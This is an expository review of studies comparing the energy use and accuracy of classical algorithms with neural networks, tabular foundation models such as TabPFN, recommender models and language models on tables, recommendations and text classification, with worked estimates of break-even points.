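Classical algorithms have long been most competitive with neural networks on tables of data, such as payment records or patient files. Whether a neural network is worth the extra energy on this data depends on how much accuracy it adds. Since 2019, a few researchers have measured both energy and accuracy, and neural networks designed for tables have recently made the comparison much less one-sided.

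### Early measurements

In a 2019 study, Lottick and colleagues trained a neural network and three classical algorithms on two tables. One held census records with each person's income bracket, and the other held records of criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. They measured energy use with the counter in an Intel processor and added an allowance for power supply losses. For each algorithm they varied one setting, such as the number of layers in the network (one to ten) or the number of trees in AdaBoost (50 to 10,000).

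Adding layers to the network increased its energy use but did not reliably improve its accuracy. Doubling the units in each layer from 100 to 200 also increased energy use and sometimes reduced accuracy. For nearest neighbours, changing the number of neighbours affected accuracy substantially but had almost no effect on energy use.

Lottick and colleagues single out nearest neighbours for performing well with consistently low energy use. On the ProPublica table, it used too little energy for the counter to register. But they measured only training, so their result is weak evidence that the algorithm would save energy in daily use.

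The spam study by Verdecchia and colleagues varied the data instead of the settings. It compared only classical algorithms, so it can't show what a neural network would have added. Trimming the data saved a lot of energy, which shows that a random forest's energy use depends on the data it is given. AdaBoost's energy use also varies with its settings, as when one version has 200 times as many trees as another.

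### A tree and a network on handwritten digits

Cruciani and Verdecchia compared a classical model, a decision tree of depth five, with a neural network that had five hidden layers. Their data were 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, which a program can treat as a table with 64 columns. They trained both models on 60% of the images and tested them on 20%, about 360 images. They ran the models on a MacBook Air with Apple's M1 chip and estimated energy with CodeCarbon, averaging over 1,000 passes through the test images.

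They also tested two ways of combining the models. The cascade is the system described earlier, in which the tree passes doubtful images to the network. An image counts as doubtful if the most common digit made up less than 80% of the training images that reached the same end point of the tree. The router is a logistic regression model that assigns each image in advance to either the tree or the network. The last column of the table is energy divided by time.

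| Method | Share handled by the tree | Accuracy | Time (ms) | Energy (µWh) | Implied power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree alone | 100% | 73% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.6 |
| Network alone | 0% | 98% | 37.44 | 40.80 | 3.9 |
| Cascade | 65% | 92% | 29.48 | 32.12 | 3.9 |
| Router | 62% | 88% | 33.13 | 30.83 | 3.4 |

The network used about 314 times as much energy as the tree. It took 288 times as long and drew about 1.09 times as much power, so its longer running time explains almost all of the difference. If CodeCarbon estimated the chip's power instead of reading it from a sensor, the two power figures might be similar regardless of how much power the chip actually drew. Either way, the energy figures add little information beyond the running times.

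Most of the running time may not even be the network's arithmetic. Suppose that calling the network takes a fixed time F, plus a time that grows with the number of images and reaches V for the whole test set. For the network alone, F + V = 37.44 milliseconds. In the cascade, the network received 35% of the images. Subtracting the time for the tree and for choosing between the models leaves 29.13 milliseconds, so

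F + 0.35V = 29.13

This gives V ≈ 12.8 and F ≈ 24.7. By this estimate, about two thirds of the network's time went on the fixed overhead of calling it, or about four fifths if calculated from the router's figures. An overhead that large would explain why the cascade saved so little. Leaner software for running the network might have saved more than the cascade did, with no loss of accuracy.

The router's larger energy saving, 24%, is doubtful. The router took longer than the cascade, so it could have used less energy only by drawing less power on average, and there is no obvious reason why it would. The router reduced running time by 12% and the cascade by 21%, and the cascade was also more accurate.

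The cascade saves little energy in absolute terms. It would have to classify about 41 billion images to save one kilowatt-hour, and it would make about 2.5 billion more mistakes than the network. The tree is also a weak representative of classical algorithms. Its depth of five limits it to 32 end points for ten digits. Nearest neighbours and logistic regression usually classify more than 90% of these images correctly, so the 25-point accuracy gap reflects the tree's shallowness more than a general weakness of classical algorithms. Cruciani and Verdecchia present the experiment as a proof of concept.

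### Networks trained on other tables

Tabular foundation models are a stronger challenge to classical algorithms. The best-known family is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Its developers train the network on synthetic tables. To make each table, their software randomly generates a set of cause-and-effect relationships, uses them to produce values, and picks some columns as inputs and one as the outcome to predict. A user then gives the trained network a real table of labelled rows along with new, unlabelled rows, and the network predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

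Merlin and Silva (2026), in *TS2TabPFN*, write the prediction that the network approximates as

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

D is the labelled table, x is a new row and y is its label. Each φ is a process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, and gives more weight to those that were plausible beforehand and fit the table well. Calculating this average exactly is infeasible, so the network learns to approximate it from the synthetic tables.

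The shortcut has something in common with nearest neighbours. As Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, the network condenses each row into a list of numbers and compares the new row with all the labelled ones. For classification, the last step is a weighted average of the known labels:

p = Σ αₙ yₙ

Here yₙ is the label of training row n, and αₙ is larger when that row is more similar to the new one. As with nearest neighbours, there is almost nothing to fit, so nearly all the computation happens at prediction. The network also compares the training rows with one another, so on large tables the computation grows with the square of the number of rows.

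Training the network in advance also takes energy, which the comparisons below leave out. TabPFN-3 has 53 million parameters in its classification version, and Prior Labs trained it on more than 8 trillion tokens, the units of data that it processes. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. At an assumed half a trillion useful operations per joule, that takes roughly 1,400 kWh, about the same as 1,900 of the XGBoost searches described earlier. The rule comes from language models and doesn't count the operations that compare rows, so the true figure could be much higher. Development takes additional energy. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), which covers an earlier version, describes training about 100 trial models just to choose the settings. However, the developers do this work once for all users, and people have downloaded the software more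 than three million times.

### Early versions against tuned trees

*Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (Gangwani and Bansal, 2025) compared the first TabPFN and another early model, TabICL, with XGBoost, LightGBM and random forests on four datasets. The tests ran on a rented machine with two processor cores and an NVIDIA T4 graphics card. The table gives results for the largest dataset, Higgs, which has 100,000 simulated particle collisions, and the smallest, which has about 4,900 wines. The times are for predicting the whole test set, which was a fifth of each dataset.

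| Model | Higgs accuracy | Higgs time (s) | Wine accuracy | Wine time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.64% | 0.019 | 89.18% | 0.005 |
| Random forest | 72.02% | 0.399 | 89.49% | 0.045 |
| TabPFN | 71.36% | 47.167 | 88.88% | 1.971 |
| TabICL | 73.29% | 960.634 | 90.00% | 4.411 |

Across the four tables, TabPFN typically took about 2,100 times as long as XGBoost, and TabICL about 11,000 times as long. On Higgs, TabICL took about 50,000 times as long as XGBoost and correctly classified about 130 more of the 20,000 test rows. Gangwani and Bansal found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the five models (p = 0.74), but with only four tables, their test could hardly have detected a difference unless it was very large.

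They measured time and memory but not energy. If the T4 ran at its rated 70 watts, TabICL used about 19 watt-hours on the 20,000 rows of the Higgs test set, or 3.4 joules per row. XGBoost would have used less than a joule for the whole set.

These ratios compare prediction times alone, which favours the tree models. Gangwani and Bansal fitted each tree model 46 times, trying 15 settings on three splits of the data and then fitting a final model, but they left all of this out of the times. The foundation models' times include processing the training rows, which is their equivalent of fitting. On the wine table, XGBoost's search would have taken longer than TabICL's whole run if the average fit took more than a tenth of a second, which is quite likely on two processor cores. Someone who needs one batch of predictions from a small table might use less energy with the foundation model.

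Gangwani and Bansal also ran TabPFN outside its intended range, on samples of up to 10,000 training rows. Prior Labs lists the first version for tables of up to 1,000 rows. The results are a reason to be cautious about using these early models on large tables, but they may not apply to newer versions.

### The 2026 versions

TabPFN-3 came out in May 2026 and handles up to a million rows. Its successor, TabPFN-3.5, followed in September. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares both models with gradient-boosted trees on TabArena, a public collection of 51 tables. TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times as often as losing. The comparison used a machine with 24 processor cores and a large NVIDIA graphics card. CatBoost is another common version of gradient-boosted trees.

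| Model | Elo | Fitting (s per 1,000 rows) | Prediction (s per 1,000 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 1.83 | 0.44 |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 1,780 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,631 | 1.33 | 0.38 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,382 | 1,346.21 | 0.04 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1,355 | 5.88 | 0.02 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,329 | 693.49 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,203 | 1.94 | 0.12 |

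TabPFN-3.5 differs greatly from the early versions. It is clearly the most accurate model in the table and fits almost 380 times as fast as tuned XGBoost, and its predictions take only about 1.4 times as long.

These results depend partly on how Prior Labs and TabArena measured time. The tests fitted eight versions of every model on different parts of the data, plus a final one, though foundation models don't normally need this. On the other hand, Prior Labs remeasured the foundation models' times without software overheads but kept TabArena's original times for the trees. Five of the seven researchers who introduced TabArena also contributed to TabPFN-3.5, so outside tests matter here.

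Several of those tests support the accuracy claim. Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, predicted three properties of explosives, such as how easily an impact sets them off. TabPFN was more accurate than tuned XGBoost on all three and more than ten times as fast. Much of that speed probably comes from skipping the search for good settings, which for XGBoost meant trying 30 settings on ten splits of each training set. Barkov, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *From field-scale to large-scale spectral libraries*, estimated soil properties from measurements of reflected light. On 46 tasks with 14,000 to 83,000 samples, TabPFN-3 had a lower error than the best classical method on 44, by a median of 14%.

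TabPFN is not the most accurate model on every dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost scored 0.819 on MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records, and TabPFN-3 scored 0.792. XGBoost also led on eICU, another intensive-care collection, but trailed on smaller tables about diabetes and heart disease. Prior Labs acknowledges that conventional neural networks, when tuned and combined, still beat TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables and on tasks where the model has to predict later rows from earlier ones. Card fraud detection is such a task, so TabArena's ranking may not apply to a bank's payments.

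### From seconds to joules

These timings don't measure electricity, and the two kinds of model run on different hardware. The rough estimates below assume that the machine draws 600 watts when TabPFN-3.5 uses the graphics card and 200 watts when tree models use the ordinary processor. If time grows in proportion to the number of rows, fitting on a table of 10,000 training rows would take about 3 watt-hours for TabPFN-3.5 and 385 watt-hours for tuned XGBoost. Each prediction would take 0.26 joules for TabPFN-3.5 and 0.06 joules for XGBoost.

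By the break-even formula, XGBoost would use less energy in total only after about 6.8 million predictions. A card company that scores a million payments a day would reach that number in about a week, while a clinic that scores 100 patients a day would take about 186 years.

The result depends heavily on how much tuning is done. TabArena's tuning tries about 200 settings, while the Fraud Detection Handbook's search tries 18. With 18 settings, the break-even point falls to about 560,000 predictions. CatBoost with default settings needs no search and would use less energy than TabPFN-3.5 after about 3,000 predictions. It is less accurate than TabPFN-3.5 but has a slightly higher rating than tuned XGBoost. On a busy service, skipping the search might therefore save more energy than changing to a neural network.

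Prior Labs has also reduced the computation needed for repeated predictions. Its software can process the training rows once and keep the results in the graphics card's memory. On an NVIDIA H100, TabPFN-3 then takes between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds per new row in batches of 100. Those times are for a single pass, and by default the model averages eight passes over differently arranged copies of the table. At an assumed 500 watts, eight passes would use between 0.4 and 12 joules per row. Pham and colleagues cite a figure of less than 0.036 joules for gradient-boosted trees, so TabPFN-3 would still use at least ten times as much. The card also has to stay on between requests to keep the stored results.

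### Converting a foundation model into trees

A company can avoid the graphics card in daily use by converting the foundation model into a small model for one table. With TabPFN-2.5, Prior Labs introduced a tool that turns a training table into either a small neural network or a set of trees. The resulting model makes predictions on an ordinary processor in under a millisecond. Prior Labs says it keeps most of the accuracy, but has not published how the conversion works.

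Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, describe an open method. The foundation model first estimates probabilities for the training rows, such as a 70% chance that a payment is fraudulent. XGBoost or CatBoost then learns from these probabilities as well as from the true labels:

loss = 0.7 × (distance from the foundation model's probabilities) + 0.3 × (error on the true labels)

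The actual formula also gives less weight to rows where the foundation model is almost certain or close to guessing. The probabilities are useful because they carry more information than a yes-or-no label. For example, two genuine payments have the same label, but one may look far more like fraud.

This works only if the table given to the foundation model does not include the label of the row being classified. Otherwise, the model in effect copies the label and assigns more than 99.9% probability to the true class. Tanna and colleagues therefore split the training table into five parts and estimate the probabilities for each part using only the other four.

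The method was tested on 153 tables. The scores use the same ranking scale as those in the Fraud Detection Handbook, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| Model | Hardware | Time per batch (ms) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | Graphics card | 151 | 0.908 |
| TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model) | Graphics card | 327 | 0.902 |
| XGBoost trained with TabICLv2 | One processor core | 1.9 | 0.882 |
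| CatBoost | One processor core | 1.2 | 0.876 |

The converted model is about 80 times as fast as TabICLv2, and the energy gap is probably much wider. If TabICLv2's graphics card drew 300 watts and the converted model's processor core drew 10, TabICLv2 would use about 45 joules per batch and the converted model about 0.02, a ratio of roughly 2,400. Running time alone would badly understate the energy difference here, unlike in the digits experiment.

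The accuracy gain is less impressive. Tanna and colleagues report that the converted XGBoost keeps 96.5% of the score of the best foundation model on each table. CatBoost reaches about 96% by the same measure without conversion. TabICLv2 leads CatBoost by 0.032 points, and the conversion preserves 0.006 of that lead, or less than a fifth. The converted model beat CatBoost on only 51% of the tables, though it won by larger margins than it lost by. The researchers describe the CatBoost baseline as tuned in the paper's summary, but they state in the method section that they did not tune it for each table, so doing that might close the gap.

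Most of the benefit came on narrow tables. The converted model gained 0.011 over CatBoost on tables with 21 columns or fewer, and 0.001 on wider ones. On a table of internet advertisements with 1,558 columns, CatBoost scored 0.978, the foundation model 0.972 and the converted trees 0.950. The card fraud table has 30 columns, so on this evidence a bank might gain very little from the conversion.

### When the classical method uses more energy

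Merlin and Silva measured energy use on time series, such as heart recordings, in which each case is a sequence of measurements. Their neural method, TS2TabPFN, used less energy than the classical methods. It turns each sequence into a row of summary numbers and gives the resulting table to TabPFN-2.5.

They compared it with two of the most accurate non-neural methods. DrCIF cuts each sequence into random intervals, calculates statistics for each and trains many trees on them. HIVE-COTE 2.0 (HC2) combines DrCIF with three other large collections of models and runs further tests to decide how much weight to give each. All the energy figures come from CodeCarbon, run on a desktop computer with an eight-core Intel processor and an NVIDIA RTX 3060 graphics card. The figures cover everything from preparing the data to making the final predictions.

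| Dataset | Classical method | Classical (Wh) | TS2TabPFN (Wh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeetleFly | HC2 | 1.54 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| ACSF1 | HC2 | 17.15 | 1.09 | 16 |
| CricketX | HC2 | 28.33 | 10.09 | 2.8 |
| CinCECGTorso | HC2 | 102.76 | 1.66 | 62 |
| LSST | HC2 | 144.68 | 34.90 | 4.1 |
| Covid3Month | DrCIF | 1.74 | 0.16 | 11 |
| FloodModeling3 | DrCIF | 7.89 | 0.41 | 19 |
| HouseholdPC1 | DrCIF | 176.33 | 59.41 | 3.0 |
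| IEEEPPG | DrCIF | 234.93 | 90.66 | 2.6 |
| BIDMC32SpO2 | DrCIF | 2,180.46 | 456.13 | 4.8 |

TS2TabPFN used less energy than DrCIF on all ten datasets, although it drew more power. On BIDMC32SpO2, the largest dataset, the computer averaged 96 watts running TS2TabPFN and 40 watts running DrCIF, but TS2TabPFN took about four hours and DrCIF took almost 55.

The saving came with little or no loss of accuracy. TS2TabPFN averaged 86.3% accuracy across 134 classification datasets and HC2 averaged 86.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In predicting numerical values, TS2TabPFN had a lower error than DrCIF on 51 of 55 datasets. However, Merlin and Silva left out 32 datasets that needed more memory than their graphics card had, so the results don't cover the largest problems.

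The exact ratios for DrCIF are uncertain because the reported times, power and energy don't all agree. On HouseholdPC1, multiplying power by time gives 318 watt-hours for DrCIF and 25 for TS2TabPFN, but the reported figures are 176 and 59. On BIDMC32SpO2, it gives 387 for TS2TabPFN, but the reported figure is 456. TS2TabPFN uses less energy than DrCIF by either calculation, and the HC2 figures are consistent.

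DrCIF might also have used less energy with different settings. Its steady 40 watts suggests that it kept only one or a few of the eight processor cores busy. The rest of the computer would then have drawn power for two days while doing little. In the Raspberry Pi tests described earlier, spreading the work over more cores saved energy.

The neural network's share of the running time varies widely between datasets. On BIDMC32SpO2, inference took 76 seconds of the four hours, and nearly all the rest was spent calculating the summary numbers and preparing the table. TS2TabPFN's advantage there comes mainly from preparation that takes less computation than DrCIF's, and a classical algorithm could use the same summary numbers. On LSST, inference took 1,192 of 1,225 seconds. Replacing TabPFN with a simple linear model might save most of that energy, but would probably reduce accuracy. TS2TabPFN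 was more accurate on 99 of the 134 classification datasets than ROCKET, which feeds similar summary numbers into a linear model. Merlin and Silva did not measure ROCKET's energy use.

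## Energy and accuracy in recommendation and text classification

A recommender system also starts from a table. Each row is a user, each column is an item, and an entry means the user bought, rated or played the item. Almost every cell is empty. In a collection of Amazon book reviews with 105,436 users and 151,802 books, about one cell in 9,300 has an entry. The model predicts which empty cells each user would fill next and lists the most likely items in order, keeping the list short.

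Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Green Recommender Systems*, measured how much energy recommender models use. They picked 23 of the most common models and 13 of the most common datasets in papers from the 2013 and 2023 ACM RecSys conferences. They ran the models on computers connected to a smart plug that took two readings a second. In each run, they trained a model and then used it to produce one ranked list for every user.

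### Recommenders measured at the plug

Several of the traditional models are forms of nearest-neighbour search. UserKNN finds users with similar histories and recommends what they chose, while ItemKNN looks for items similar to those the user already has. SVD and NMF are matrix methods. They give each user and each item a short list of numbers, u and v, and multiply the two lists to predict how much the user will like the item:

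score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

The deep models use neural networks for this. MacridVAE, for example, compresses a user's history into a few numbers and expands them into a score for every item. The table gives the average energy per run for some of the models on twelve datasets.

| Model | Kind | Energy per run (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity (same list for everyone) | Traditional | 0.007 |
| UserKNN | Traditional | 0.03 |
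| ItemKNN | Traditional | 0.04 |
| MultiDAE | Deep | 0.06 |
| LightGCN | Deep | 0.12 |
| NMF | Traditional | 0.25 |
| SVD | Traditional | 0.28 |
| DGCF | Deep | 1.46 |
| MacridVAE | Deep | 1.79 |

Deep models used 0.68 kWh per run on average, about eight times the 0.09 kWh used by traditional models. But the two groups overlap. LightGCN and MultiDAE used less than half as much energy as SVD, and a few very energy-intensive networks raise the average for deep learning.

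Wegmeth and colleagues scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which covers the first ten items on each list. Each item the user actually chose adds 1 / log₂(position + 1) to a sum, which is 1 for first place and 0.29 for tenth. Dividing the sum by the best possible sum gives a score between 0 and 1. On average, the deep models ranked items no better than the traditional ones. The three best models were UserKNN, ItemKNN and MacridVAE, and MacridVAE used almost 60 times as much energy as UserKNN.

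All the models ran with their default settings, so tuning might change the ranking. Tuning would also widen the energy gap, since trying 16 settings five times each would take 143 kWh for MacridVAE and 2.4 kWh for UserKNN.

The choice of computer mattered about as much as the choice between deep and traditional models. The same experiments used 0.33 kWh on a workstation with an NVIDIA graphics card and 0.03 kWh on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M1 chip, although the laptop took about three times as long. Some of the models did not run on Apple's chips.

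### When the neural network uses less energy

Training SVD took 0.0004 kWh, and each round of predictions took 0.28 kWh. MacridVAE was the reverse, with 1.75 kWh for training and 0.04 kWh per round. The break-even formula gives

N* = (1.75 − 0.0004) / (0.28 − 0.04) ≈ 7.3

After seven rounds, SVD has used 1.96 kWh and MacridVAE 2.03. After eight, SVD has used 2.24 and MacridVAE 2.07, so SVD becomes the costlier model during the eighth round. (Another passage of the paper implies that training SVD took ten times as much energy, but this hardly changes the result.)

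A shop that makes new lists every night and retrains once a week would use slightly less energy with SVD. If it retrained only every 30 days, SVD would use 8.4 kWh over that period and MacridVAE 2.95 kWh. If it retrained every night, MacridVAE would always use more energy. Tuning also delays the break-even point. If the shop first tried 16 settings for each model, MacridVAE would need about 100 rounds to break even.

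The reversal is probably due in large part to software and hardware. SVD and MacridVAE came from different program libraries, and SVD ran on an ordinary processor while MacridVAE ran on a graphics card. ImplicitMF, another matrix method, scores items in much the same way as SVD but used only 0.10 kWh for a whole run. A more efficient implementation of SVD might therefore push the break-even point much further out or remove it.

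A shop could also use UserKNN instead of either. Its whole run took about 0.03 kWh, slightly less than MacridVAE's predictions alone, and its rankings were about as good. On these figures, MacridVAE would use more energy than UserKNN however many rounds the shop ran.

### From one run to a whole paper

Wegmeth and colleagues also report that emissions from recommender experiments rose 42-fold between 2013 and 2023. This figure compares 7.09 grams of CO2e for a traditional model on a 2013 dataset and an older computer with 294.9 grams for a deep model on a 2023 dataset and a 2023 workstation. The electricity grid also differs between the two. The 42-fold rise is therefore a different quantity from the eightfold gap between deep and traditional models.

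Emissions from the world's electricity grid fell from about 543 to 481 grams per kWh over the decade, so the gap in energy, about 47-fold, is somewhat larger than the gap in emissions. If the choice of model accounts for a factor of eight, bigger datasets and different machines account for the remaining factor of six. The dataset can greatly affect energy use. An average run took 0.001 kWh on a small music dataset and 1.36 kWh on the Yelp dataset, which has about 60 times as many entries.

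The 2013 figure is also uncertain. At 543 grams per kWh, emissions of 7.09 grams correspond to 0.013 kWh, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.1 kWh for the 2013 ranking models on the older computer. Using 0.1 kWh, emissions would have risen only about fivefold. The lower figure may include models that predict ratings, which used less energy than those that rank items.

The paper's summary describes the 42-fold gap as one between papers, although the underlying figures are for single runs. To estimate the energy behind a whole paper, Wegmeth and colleagues assumed that a typical 2023 paper tests seven models on three datasets with 16 settings each:

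7 × 3 × 16 × 0.45 kWh = 151.2 kWh

Wegmeth and colleagues then multiplied this by 40 to cover trial runs, bugs and repeated experiments, which gives 6,048 kWh. The factor of 40 is an estimate from a survey. They asked practitioners and the developers of three recommender libraries how much computing a paper takes compared with running its final experiments once, and the median answer was 40. The answers ranged from 5 to 300, which would put the total between 756 and 45,360 kWh.

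The study itself used about 6,600 kWh, so a total of several thousand kWh for one paper is at least possible. But the study tested far more models than a typical paper does and repeated experiments on several computers. The estimate for a paper is much less certain than the metered figure of 0.45 kWh per run, because it multiplies that figure by 13,440.

### Sorting public comments about nuclear waste

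Classical algorithms take columns of numbers as input, so text must first be converted into numbers. The simplest method counts how often each word occurs. TF-IDF adjusts the counts to give less weight to words or letter sequences found in nearly every text. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network produces from the whole text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

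Zschache and Hartwig (2025), who work at the German Environment Agency, tested all three on a real administrative task in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*. Germany is looking for a site to store high-level radioactive waste, and members of the public sent in comments on the possible areas. The task is to assign each comment to one of 14 topics so that it can be forwarded to the right department. They used 378 comments that already had a topic. They trained classical models on half of them, tested on the other 189, and repeated this with ten different splits.

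The language models received only the text and the list of topics, with no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot use. The energy figures are CodeCarbon estimates for classifying all 189 test comments on a machine with NVIDIA H100 graphics cards.

| Model | Accuracy | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.43 | under 0.01 |
| XGBoost on TF-IDF | 0.47 | under 0.01 |
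| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 5.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.51 | 48.66 |
| DeepSeek Llama 70B (reasons before answering) | 0.46 | 702.06 |

Logistic regression on embeddings was the most accurate model and used about 1/400 as much energy as Qwen 2.5 72B, the best language model. It used about 2.3 joules per comment, while Qwen used 0.26 watt-hours (about 940 joules), close to the 0.24 watt-hours of a median Gemini prompt. The reasoning model DeepSeek Llama 70B used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B and was slightly less accurate.

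None of the models is accurate enough to use without human review, since even the best one put more than four in ten comments under the wrong topic. The best model also isn't purely classical, because it applies logistic regression to embeddings from a small neural network. Without that network, the best classical result is XGBoost's 0.47, which is below Qwen 2.5 72B's score but slightly above the smaller Qwen model's.

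The classical models also had the advantage of 189 labelled comments. A language model has to infer what an official means by a topic such as "data availability", and a few examples in the prompt might have helped. Zschache and Hartwig deliberately kept their prompt simple and say that in practice they would add background on the categories.

The language models' energy use also depended on the hardware. The smaller Qwen model used more energy on the H100 (5.58 watt-hours) than on the older V100 (2.63 watt-hours), because a one-word answer leaves most of the newer chip's capacity idle. Splitting the larger model across two machines nearly doubled its energy use.

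### News and reviews

Zschache and Hartwig repeated the test on public datasets, with 200 texts for training and 200 for testing. For two of these datasets, the table compares logistic regression on embeddings with the most accurate language model.

| Task | Logistic regression | Energy (Wh) | Best language model | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4) | 0.83 | 0.0021 | 0.88 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 34.15 |
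| Yelp reviews (1 to 5 stars) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.68 (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 38.20 |

On news, the language model classified ten more articles correctly out of 200 than logistic regression and used about 16,000 times as much energy. That ratio is uncertain because the logistic regression and XGBoost runs were probably too short for CodeCarbon's 15-second sampling. Both methods used the same embeddings, and computing those should take most of the energy. Yet XGBoost used 0.03 watt-hours on news, 14 times as much as logistic regression, while on Yelp logistic regression used four times as much as XGBoost. With XGBoost's figure, the ratio on news would still be about 1,100.

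On Yelp reviews, the language model clearly scored highest. Telling a three-star review from a four-star one depends on tone and qualification, and 200 examples may be too few to teach a simple model to recognize these. The smaller Qwen model achieved much of the gain, scoring 0.60 with an eighth of the larger one's energy. Language models also scored highest on film reviews. On an emotion classification test, logistic regression scored 0.59 and the best language model scored 0.61.

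The language models may have been trained on the public datasets, though probably not on the German comments. Such training would inflate their accuracy on the public datasets. The smaller Qwen model's score on the four news topics may instead be too low. It scored 0.01, where random guessing would score about 0.25, and may well have identified the topics but answered in a form that the scoring program did not accept.

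### Tests with 2026 models

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, so newer models might have changed the result. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models against complement naive Bayes, a version of naive Bayes that learns each class from the texts outside it. This helps when some classes have few examples. The method classifies a text by adding up stored weights for the words and word pairs in it, which takes very little computation.

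The classical model learned from about 10,000 labelled texts per task. Sada and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) an 8-billion-parameter language model on the same labels. The other language models received no examples.

| Model | Amazon reviews (2 classes) | AG News (4) | 20 Newsgroups (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement naive Bayes | 88.2% | 89.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2% | 93.3% | 76.3% |
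| Qwen3.6-27B, zero-shot | 97.8% | 89.0% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, zero-shot | 97.4% | 83.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, zero-shot | 98.0% | 84.8% | 66.4% |

Much as in the older tests, the language models were far better at judging whether a review was positive, but not at sorting texts by topic. Using larger models did not improve results on AG News, the collection of news articles that Zschache and Hartwig also used. Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored 87.0% on it.

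Sada and colleagues conclude that naive Bayes is the best choice for most research computing users who have labelled text, but the accuracy figures are less favourable to it. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B beat it on every task, by four to nine points. The table also makes naive Bayes look better than it should against the zero-shot models on AG News, because its score comes from 2,000 articles and theirs from only 500. In a later test that combined two models, apparently on those 500 articles, naive Bayes scored 85.6% and Qwen3.6-27B 88.8%. The reported significance test (p = 0.07) also fits a gap of about three points better than a tie.

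To check whether the language models had memorised the Amazon reviews, Sada and colleagues used financial news labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. Naive Bayes scored 81.7%, Qwen3.6-27B 73.0% and Qwen3.5-397B 63.6%. Naive Bayes had learned from labelled examples how the annotators used the three words, whereas the language models were given no such examples. Sada and colleagues present the result as a win for naive Bayes even where no labels exist, but naive Bayes cannot work without labels.

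There is less evidence on energy. Sada and colleagues measured power only for small models they ran themselves. OLMo-2-1B, with about 1.5 billion parameters, drew 341 watts on a graphics card while classifying 200 texts a second, or 1.70 joules per text. For naive Bayes, they assumed the processor drew 150 watts and measured 7,979 texts a second, which gives about 0.02 joules per text. By these figures, OLMo-2-1B used about 90 times as much energy per text as naive Bayes. If energy grows with the number of parameters, a one-word answer from Qwen3.6-27B would take about 31 joules, about 1,600 times as much as naive Bayes. The true figure is probably higher, because Qwen3.6-27B wrote out its reasoning before answering.

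*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with fine-tuned BERT-family networks. The smaller networks were about as accurate, often more so, and cost between a hundredth and a tenth as much to run. However, they were trained on between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled texts, and the study compares cost and response time, not energy.

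### Commit messages and unfamiliar data

Bexell, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the performance of ML model size for classification*, built classifiers of very different sizes to sort commit messages, the short notes programmers write to explain changes to software. They found that naive Bayes and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word, performed about as well as large language models. Slides by Bexell and Gullstrand Heander, *Stop wasting energy!*, give the figures.

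| Model | Parameters | Score on test data | Score on independent data | Inference energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 8,000 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| LSTM | 1.1 million | 0.67 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| DistilBERT | 67 million | 0.66 | 0.38 | 14 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 0.64 | 0.34 | 320 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.66 | 0.35 | 380 |

Llama 3 scored 0.02 higher than naive Bayes but used almost 1,300 times as much energy. The slides don't include the number of messages the energy figures cover, so the ratios are more useful than the joules.

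Every model's score fell by almost half on the independent data, and Llama 3 ended up 0.01 ahead of naive Bayes and slightly behind the LSTM. These results don't support the common argument that large models should handle unfamiliar material better because they were trained on so much text. With scores this low, none of the models would be much use on messages from another source, so a developer would first need labelled messages from that source.

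The legal-text tests by Gultekin and colleagues also favoured light methods, both during model selection and in use. The similar results across such different texts are notable, but most of these tests sort texts by topic or purpose, which a few characteristic words can be enough to identify.

### When a large model earns its energy

Large models are easiest to justify when there are few labelled examples. In *Responsible and Sustainable AI*, Kaplan, Keim and colleagues used only 153 summaries of research papers to test how well models could identify which of 13 evaluation methods each paper used. They compared models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is low if a model misses many correct labels or assigns many wrong ones. BERT and four similar networks, fine-tuned on the summaries, scored between 0.11 and 0.14. Mistral 7B, a language model given no labelled examples, scored 0.31 and caused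 3.4 times the emissions of BERT. Llama 2 70B caused 17 times the emissions of Mistral and scored only 0.19, so the extra energy was worthwhile only for Mistral. Kaplan and colleagues did not test a classical algorithm.

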